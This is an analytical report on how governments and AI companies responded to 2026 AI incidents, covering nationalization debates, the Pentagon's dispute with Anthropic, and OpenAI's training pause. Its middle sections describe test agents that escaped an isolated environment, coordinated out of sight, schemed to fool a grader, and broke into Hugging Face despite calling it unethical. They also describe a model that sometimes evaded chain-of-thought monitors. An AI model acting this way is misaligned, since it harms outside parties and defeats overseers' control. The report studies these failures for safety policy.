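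The two forecasts disagree more about the merger than about ownership. Aschenbrenner said that the project need not look like literal nationalization, and compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Those companies compete for contracts, so the comparison fits soft nationalization better than it fits a merged laboratory.

### Who did it, and with which model?

Investigators could probably trace a cyberattack to AI more easily than they could trace a pandemic. If the hackers had used a model over the internet, its developer might have records of their requests. But if they had downloaded a publicly available open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the developer would have no such records.

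The response should also depend on whose model the attackers used. If they had used a free Chinese model, taking over OpenAI and Anthropic would not have stopped them. If they had used one American company's model, the blame might fall on that company alone, as it did on Cruise.

Even if everyone agreed that AI was to blame, people might not want a national project, because a public frightened by an AI-assisted plague may want less AI, and Aschenbrenner's project would build more powerful AI as fast as possible. Much would depend on who the attackers were. If they were a small terrorist group, the obvious remedy would be to restrict access to dangerous models. An attack by a hostile government would give officials a reason to want stronger AI than the enemy's, much as fear of a German bomb led to the Manhattan Project.

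### What the law allows

The most likely legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety tests relied on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a much more aggressive use. Under the act, the president can compel companies to accept defense contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A government that reserved enough computing power for its own project could in effect prevent companies outside the project from training leading models, without owning any of those companies.

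A court might stop a president from seizing AI companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Truman had relied on his general powers as president, so a president acting under the Defense Production Act would have a better case. But that law lets the president order a company to sell services to the government, which is very different from ordering its owners to hand it over, and no contract can make researchers stay in their jobs.

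Congress could also pass a new law after an attack. The Cairo Review sees an early sign of contingency planning in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came close to using the Defense Production Act against an AI company in February 2026. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

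On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defense business, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

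At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

The courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable for military operations. CCIA, a technology lobby group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increases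 uncertainty for contractors.

The outcome is still open because Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, since it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

This dispute fits soft nationalization better than Aschenbrenner's forecast. Officials wanted control over how the military could use a model, and when they did not get it, they excluded the company instead of taking it over. Hegseth could do this because, as he told Anthropic, the Pentagon had many other suppliers without such objections. Competition among AI companies therefore gives a government a reason not to merge them, since with a single national laboratory, the government would have no alternative if that laboratory failed or its staff refused an order.

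The dispute is weaker evidence about what would follow a disaster. Nobody had attacked the country, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on AI, whereas the victims of an attack would probably want more. Aschenbrenner's period of 2027 to 2028 also has not begun yet. Still, the threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that senior officials already consider it an option to compel companies.

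### From takeover to merger

A formal takeover would be expensive. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, so buying both at those prices would cost about $1.8 trillion. Google DeepMind would be even harder to take over, because it is part of a much larger company whose other products depend on its models.

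*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that governments rarely need to own the technologies their armed forces depend on. Electricity, steel, computing and the internet are all essential to military power, and the state usually just buys them. This is a good answer to the claim that military importance leads to nationalization, but it is less convincing after a misuse disaster, when officials would mainly want to keep others from getting the technology. Even then, they might prefer to regulate sellers and buyers, as they do with explosives.

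A merger would need still more cooperation. The companies have different software, data centers and working habits, and some of their researchers chose one employer because they distrusted another. Officials could instead keep the companies separate under a joint committee, which would let the companies share dangerous findings and divide up the work. Officials could call this a national project, though the companies might still compete within it.

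Once the government controlled the supply of chips, keeping out American rivals would probably be far easier than keeping out foreign ones. A few cloud companies run most of the large computing clusters, so officials could give orders to them without searching the country for hidden projects.

### Public ownership for other reasons

The main American debate about public ownership of AI in 2026 began with money and democratic control, and had little to do with weapons. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so everyone should share in the wealth it creates. He proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock.

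Sanders introduced the bill on June 18. Quartz (2026) reported that it would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, and that a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. His office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). If half of the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total, far more than OpenAI and Anthropic together, so the bill would presumably also cover some of the largest established technology companies.

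Support for the general idea crossed party lines. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that he wanted the public to have shares in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reported that Altman was suggesting a 5% stake in each leading company.

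Trump had already said on June 5 that public stakes would make Americans partners in the AI revolution, which would be "a beautiful thing." Earlier that day, David Sacks, his former AI czar, had warned that nationalization would speed up "the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward." *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports both remarks and cites an estimate that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies. But *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies.

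An attack would strengthen the case for controlling who can use dangerous models, but not the case for taking a share of profits from companies such as OpenAI. The two goals could still reinforce each other. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, a free-market critique, argues that a government that shares in profits will inevitably gain a say in what companies do. Sanders's bill would deliberately give the government that say by letting the commission vote against corporate decisions it thought harmful. If the fund already existed when an attack occurred, officials could quickly influence every large AI company, though they would have much less power with only a 5% stake.

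### Owning five companies or commanding one

State ownership of AI companies does not determine whether development is concentrated in a single project. If a state owned half of each of five companies that kept competing, AI development would remain multipolar. A state with no stake in any company could still concentrate development in one project by controlling the chips.

| Arrangement | Share the state owns | Leading American projects |
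|---|---|---|
| Altman's reported proposal | 5% of each company | Several |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each company | Several |
| Voluntary merger through defense contracts | Possibly none | One |
| Chips reserved for a government project | Possibly none | One |
| Full nationalization and merger | 100% | One |

The US government has taken control of companies before without merging them. In the 2008 financial crisis, it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and kept them as separate businesses.

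Shared ownership might still weaken competition. An investor who owns half of every company gains little when one takes customers from another, and loses money when they all spend heavily on the same work. Sanders's commission might therefore press the companies to share research or stop duplicating each other's training runs. Development would then become more centrally directed, even though the number of companies stayed the same.

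### Pooled chips and lost researchers

A merger could speed up research by combining the companies' chips. The amateur Taiwan simulation assumes that research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips. The five largest American owners together have about eight times as many chips as OpenAI had, so a project using all of them would work a little under three times as fast as OpenAI. That is close to an upper limit, because the government would have to take the chips away from hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses them. The merged project would also save the effort companies now spend rediscovering one another's secrets.

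Security would slow the work. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Many of the best people might quit, and foreign citizens might not get clearance. The June order briefly had a similar effect on Anthropic's foreign employees. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized Chinese laboratory could fall behind, even with privileged access to computing power, if it lost its best researchers and had to answer to bureaucrats, and the same could happen in the United States.

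Government purchasing rules would cause further delays unless Congress waived them. Aschenbrenner himself expects officials to be late and clumsy, and recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for the first $6,000 of government money for his uranium research.

A merger would probably slow AI development at first and might speed it up later, and the timing of these effects matters more than the final speed. Suppose that a merger stops useful research for six months while people and equipment move to secure sites, and that the new project then works 50% faster than the separate companies would have. It would need a year and a half from the start of the merger to make up for the lost time. At only 20% faster, it would need three years. Losing human researchers would matter less if AI systems were already doing most of the research.

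The government's aim would also affect the pace. A project started after a terrorist attack might use much of its computing power for defenses and safety tests, while one started because China seemed to be ahead would probably use more of it to build stronger models.

### China's likely response

A single national project would not give the United States a global monopoly on AI, because Chinese developers are close behind. The likely result is a race between two countries, with development more concentrated than it is now.

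Beijing could respond without nationalizing AI companies. The Cairo Review describes China's present approach as "state steering", in which officials influence private companies through licensing, government purchases, access to computing power and the Communist Party's own channels. It predicts that Beijing would tighten these controls first, because a takeover could drive away the engineers who make the companies useful. Beijing could go further if there were evidence that American laboratories had reached a dangerous level of ability while China still depended on private companies with other priorities.

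Each government may also misread the other. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit its use of strategic technology. Americans often assume that Chinese AI companies are effectively state projects. An American merger meant to prevent another terrorist attack could therefore look to Beijing like preparation for war, and Beijing might speed up its own work.

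Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States build a clear lead and then use it to bargain. Washington would pool resources with allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects. China would have little reason to accept while it was only months behind. The United States could also lose its lead if someone stole the merged project's model, which is one reason for the extensive security that would slow the project down.

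### Other responses to an attack

A government could reduce the risk of another attack without merging any companies by requiring developers to get a license before releasing the most capable models and to check who is using them. Licensing can leave several companies competing, although large ones could more easily afford the paperwork. It would not restrict models that people had already downloaded.

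Limits on open-weight models would address the models that are hardest to monitor. An American ban would stop new American releases, but Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs, and the ban might even help them find users. The Cairo Review argues that foreign governments and companies will prefer Chinese open-weight models if Washington can cut off American ones without warning. A shift to Chinese models would make AI development less concentrated worldwide and put more capable models beyond any government's control.

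Giving defenders broad access to strong models works better against some attacks than others. Early access to Mythos let companies repair their software, and similar access could help biologists design vaccines, but a vaccine takes much longer to test and distribute than a software update. The government's own defenses are also understaffed. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that America's civilian cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its workforce, roughly 1,000 employees, and planned to refill just over 300 positions.

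Frazier and Rozenshtein propose two milder uses of the Defense Production Act. One section lets the president survey companies, so officials could ask every quarter what the leading laboratories' unreleased models can do. Another lets competitors make voluntary agreements and gives them a defense against antitrust lawsuits. AI companies could use it to agree not to deploy models with certain dangerous abilities. The attorney general would first have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, which should be easier to argue after an attack.

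Such an agreement could slow releases at every leading American company at once while keeping the companies separate. It would also be much quicker to arrange than a merger, since the companies would keep their staff, buildings and owners. After an attack by a small group, a mix of licensing, restricted releases and help for defenders therefore seems more likely than a single national project. An attack by a foreign government would make a merger more plausible, especially if Congress believed the attacker had the stronger AI.

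## The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, without being told to. OpenAI then paused some of its training but kept selling its products, so the break-in affected AI development more directly than the June order against Anthropic, which probably didn't affect training.

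### What the agents wanted

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it turned off safeguards that its products normally have. Starting on July 7, it ran tens of thousands of agents, which should have had no internet access or contact with one another.

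Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not lead to the code. On July 8, an agent with one of these tasks left a request for help on an internal server that the agents used to install software, and other agents soon answered. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

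Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the codes without breaking into anything. But they had also found the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a grader would check how they got each code. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the grader. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they got into production systems and copied some private data and code.

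OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the codes they had already calculated, so the attack gained them nothing.

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly agrees with METR, noting that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right code. The difference matters for safety because an agent trying to satisfy an imaginary grader, unlike one that only wants an answer, has no obvious point at which to stop.

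METR's evidence has limits. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. About 5% of the attackers were copies of Sol, and the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators. The conclusion about motive still seems sound, because the agents discussed the grader at length in messages that the investigators could check themselves.

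### Misalignment or a badly designed test?

The design of the test contributed. According to OpenAI's technical report, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

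The agents did not have to attack another company just because their task was impossible. The instructions allowed only one method, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, then joined it anyway. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack grew, over 90% took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from copying private data.

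The behavior began before this test. During training in May, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI found that cheating and serious unauthorized communication became more common as training went on, because agents sometimes earned rewards that way.

Other models have done similar things in other tests, and a mistake in one company's test can't explain those cases. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

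The break-in was therefore a case of misalignment brought out by a badly designed test. It was an accident from OpenAI's point of view, but the agents did foresee the harm, since their own reasoning described what they were doing. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood called the behavior score-seeking rather than a long-term scheme.

The diagnosis affects how long a company needs to stop. It can fix a faulty test in days and then resume. If training itself rewards cheating, the company has to change how it trains its models and then check that the change worked, which could take much longer.

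### Seven weeks of missed signs

An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the board during an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents then overloaded the server until it crashed on July 4. Engineers rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

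Small failures came before the large one, as people who expect a slow takeoff to give warnings would predict. These warnings did little good because staff treated them as ordinary security faults, and the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know what the board meant. OpenAI slowed its research only after the agents had harmed another company.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing which AI model was responsible |
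| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to an intrusion in its own systems, which it links to Hugging Face the next day |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |
| August 7 | OpenAI says its next model, Astra, may have "critical" hacking ability, and pauses Astra work that lacks new security controls |
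| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had held back for longer |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |

### When was the pause?

News reports differ on the timing of the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that OpenAI "is pausing some model work", while Nolan placed the two-week pause in August. OpenAI gave the pause's length but not its dates.

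OpenAI's announcements narrow down when the two-week pause began. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, describes the pause in the past tense, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says it came after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI detected the intrusion on July 19, so the pause presumably began no earlier than that. If it was over by August 18, it began no later than August 4. When the public learned of the pause, only the longer holds on particular work were still in effect.

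### What stopped and what continued

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns high scores. OpenAI did not mention pausing pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data.

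OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. That run was for future versions of Astra, so Astra's release did not depend on it. OpenAI has not said when the hold began, but it ended on August 28, so it lasted less than six weeks if it began after the discovery of the intrusion.

Some experiments also stopped because they could not meet the new security rules. Right after the discovery, OpenAI paused research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then approved projects one at a time. On August 18, many Astra projects were still waiting for approval.

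OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was still using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's repairs, and no outside body confirmed which runs had stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Without verification, a company could count a run it had to delay anyway as part of a pause.

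### A lasting cost of about 20%

The new monitoring will continue after the pause. Automated detectors now monitor models at Sol's level or above whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests, and monitor Astra whenever it uses tools. If a detector raises the most serious kind of alarm, staff should stop the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for inference (producing a model's output) in the work it covers, not to all of OpenAI's computing. On a fixed budget, researchers could run about 17% less of the monitored work. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as the amateur Taiwan simulation assumes, research would slow by at most about 9%.

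OpenAI could make up that loss fairly soon. Its computing power has recently grown three- to fourfold a year, and at that rate it grows by 20% in seven to nine weeks. False alarms and slower approvals could slow research more than the lost computing power does, since stopping an experiment delays the people waiting for its results.

### Did the break-in cause the slowdown?

OpenAI had another reason to slow down. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy it first published in 2023, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the "critical" level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

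- find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, and it announced that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold.

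OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). If so, the framework may account for much of what commentators attributed to the break-in.

The two-week pause began by August 4, so it was not a response to the conclusion that OpenAI reached on August 6, although early test results may already have worried its staff. The company's remark was also about the safeguards as a whole, while *Path to Astra* links the pause to the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same order of events: strict controls followed the break-in, and further ones were added once Astra looked critical.

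| Measure | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Shutting down the research model | The break-in |
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | The break-in |
| Pausing Astra work that lacked the new controls | Astra's hacking ability |
| Holding back the largest planned run | Both |
| Limiting access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities | Astra's hacking ability |

Forlini says OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to pausing once a model became critical. The 2025 version is less strict. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while OpenAI develops a critical model, and a pause only if those safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework.

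The threshold required strong safeguards, and the break-in showed that OpenAI's existing ones were weak. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment that the agents escaped from and had considered it secure. Without the break-in, it might also have judged its existing isolation adequate for Astra in August and kept training.

The two causes were also less separate than OpenAI's statements suggest. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But on July 19, agents from another unreleased model in Astra's family gained control of an OpenAI research cluster, using material the earlier intruders had left behind. The intrusions were evidence of what such models could do.

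Pressure from employees may also have contributed to the pause. More than 1,100 people at AI companies had signed a letter on July 28 about pacing AI development, and several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have quit without a pause.

The Astra restrictions would probably have come anyway in a milder form, but OpenAI probably would not have paused training early or shut down the research model, because in July it had no reason under the framework to do either.

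### Delay and competition

OpenAI released Astra four weeks after announcing the slowdown and about six and a half weeks after discovering the intrusion. The delay was almost certainly shorter than six and a half weeks, because a delay that long would mean Astra was ready in July and OpenAI made no progress on it afterward. A delay of a few weeks is more likely, but OpenAI never gave an original release date to compare with.

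OpenAI used some of that time to develop Astra, a better-behaved model. When it repeated the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation with tempting targets nearby, Sol tried to attack the targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Because both models faced the same tasks, the result is further evidence that training was to blame as well as test design. The system card cautions that a model that has no failures in tests is not necessarily reliable elsewhere.

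OpenAI's competitive position hardly suffered. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the comparisons OpenAI published. Those were OpenAI's own tests, but a company that had fallen far behind would have struggled to produce such results. Anthropic, Google and Meta announced updates to their leading models the same week.

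Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said on August 14 that it would not need to stop work on its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Around September 1, it disclosed that, like OpenAI, it had paused some training. It had held back riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions in tests. Most of that training had resumed, but some remained on hold, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

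Anthropic paused even though it had weakened its 2023 promise to do so. In February 2026 it had argued that the world might become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pauses were partial and short enough that neither company risked falling far behind. By September 2, no other leading company had disclosed a pause, so Google and Meta may have gained a little time.

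Unlike Cruise, OpenAI chose which work to pause, kept selling its models, and could resume when it was satisfied with its own repairs. The break-in probably slowed the two leading companies by weeks without noticeably changing how concentrated AI development was.

### Would another warning be as visible?

In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the break-in a major warning shot that might be the last. METR could reconstruct the attack because the agents wrote out their plans in their chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. An attack by Astra might be harder to reconstruct, which gives some reason for the investigator's concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI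 instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides complex plans on its own initiative, and Astra broke fewer rules overall than Sol. But OpenAI's new monitoring depends partly on reading the chain of thought. If later models' reasoning gets harder to read faster than their behavior improves, OpenAI could see fewer alarms and less reason to pause even as the danger grows.

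## Would misalignment incidents bring a wider pause?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models took unauthorized actions. A wider pause would need other companies or governments to join. Several people who consider AI extremely dangerous had long doubted that a warning event would lead them to do so. The nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in are a good test of their arguments.

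### What Covid-19 did not change

In early 2021, Nate Soares of MIRI was advising people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. Covid-19 seemed like a good reason for governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more contagious or deadly. But Soares concluded in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that campaigners had achieved almost nothing, even after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. He thought restricting AI would be much harder, because enormous commercial interests want AI to advance, while only a handful of scientists wanted to continue the virus research.

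Readers of the post objected that Covid-19 is only one example. Governments acted forcefully after the September 11 attacks and dealt with the Year 2000 computer bug before it did much harm, and the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. A defender of Soares replied that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these, so campaigners would have to get a government to perform better than any ever had.

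Another weakness of the comparison with Covid-19 is that scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began in a laboratory, so supporters of gain-of-function research never had to answer for a proven accident. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted within a week of Hugging Face's disclosure that its models were responsible. Covid-19 may also have prompted a response, but a late one. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, acknowledge in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though there was little coordination with other countries.

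### Near misses and clumsy systems

A warning that harms nobody is easy to dismiss. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern calls the usual idea of a warning shot circular, because people who want a warning before they worry about AI are waiting for whatever event convinces them. Early failures also tend to look amateurish. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot could not carry out its threats, so people set them to music and shared them as jokes. Gwern compares this to plane crashes and industrial accidents, where staff had often seen small faults and stopped worrying about them when nothing bad followed.

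Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster people survive will come from a much weaker AI. People may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, AI companies could say they had to build stronger models quickly to defend against the next one. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies could say a smarter model would have noticed.

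They also doubt that AI companies can learn much from their failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA was able to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. AI companies usually just retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare. OpenAI's test results for Astra fit this description fairly well, since they show that the model behaved better but not what changed inside it.

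### When a warning could work

Yudkowsky and Soares describe one way a small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Officials who already wanted such a ban could use a minor AI disaster in the same way.

Campaigners had done some of this preparation before July 2026. More than 50,000 people had signed a 2025 call for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Repeated incidents also helped their case, because people could dismiss a single escape from a test as one company's mistake. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed an incident (Mascellino, 2026,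 *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Researchers who favor halting AI development have proposed eight conditions for a warning to lead to effective action. Here are rough judgments of how well the Hugging Face break-in met them:

| Condition | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Likely to occur | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | Probably met, since the agents were far from able to seize power |
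| Visceral | Weak, since nobody was hurt and most people do not use Hugging Face |
| Sudden | Met at first, though later incidents may have made it seem routine |
| Unexpected | Met for most of the public |
| Attributed to AI | Met, since OpenAI confirmed it |
| Causes a backlash against AI development | Partly met |
| A response is ready | Partly met, since there were bills but no agreed way to slow every company |

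The break-in was easier to attribute to AI than an AI-assisted pandemic probably would be, but its harm was much less visceral. It was therefore more likely to persuade experts than to frighten voters.

### Support from inside the companies

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison gives a later figure of 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

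According to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers made up only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But senior researchers were much more likely to sign, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

This was more than some forecasters had expected. One commenter on Soares's post mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The letter suggests that 7% was too low, but only if the break-in was a major reason for it. The signers wrote about the speed of automated research and did not mention Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Organizers would have struggled to negotiate the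 wording and collect over 1,100 names in a week, so they probably began before the public knew who had attacked Hugging Face. The break-in then brought the letter more attention and perhaps more signers.

The request was also modest. Fortune (2026) described it as asking for help building tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary." Soares, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the signers were understating the danger. He said officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about its safety. Mowshowitz replied that many of the most important signers would not have signed a more strongly worded letter. The 2026 letter won far more support inside the companies than the 2023 pause letter had, partly because it didn't require anyone to stop doing anything.

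Stronger statements followed in September. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported a surge in public attention to AI risk in that month's newsletter. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said the incidents should be "a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to coordinate on pacing.

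In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the July letter, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He expected progress to seem fast even with a slowdown. Besides the incidents, AI's rapid progress since about the summer had helped change his mind. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, major developers backed the call, but governments had no consensus on what to do.

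### Trump's answer

President Trump chose voluntary promises over new rules. On September 29, he and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed to:

- monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
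- have an outside auditor check it too;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He promised not to "stifle" the technology. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

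In October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It began by telling companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3, it and the six companies agreed that the companies would hire auditors, form monitoring teams and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, and set minimum internal standards by January 31.

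The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that broke its promises would face no automatic penalty, though the June order against Anthropic showed that the government can pressure a company in other ways.

### Lawsuits and foreign governments

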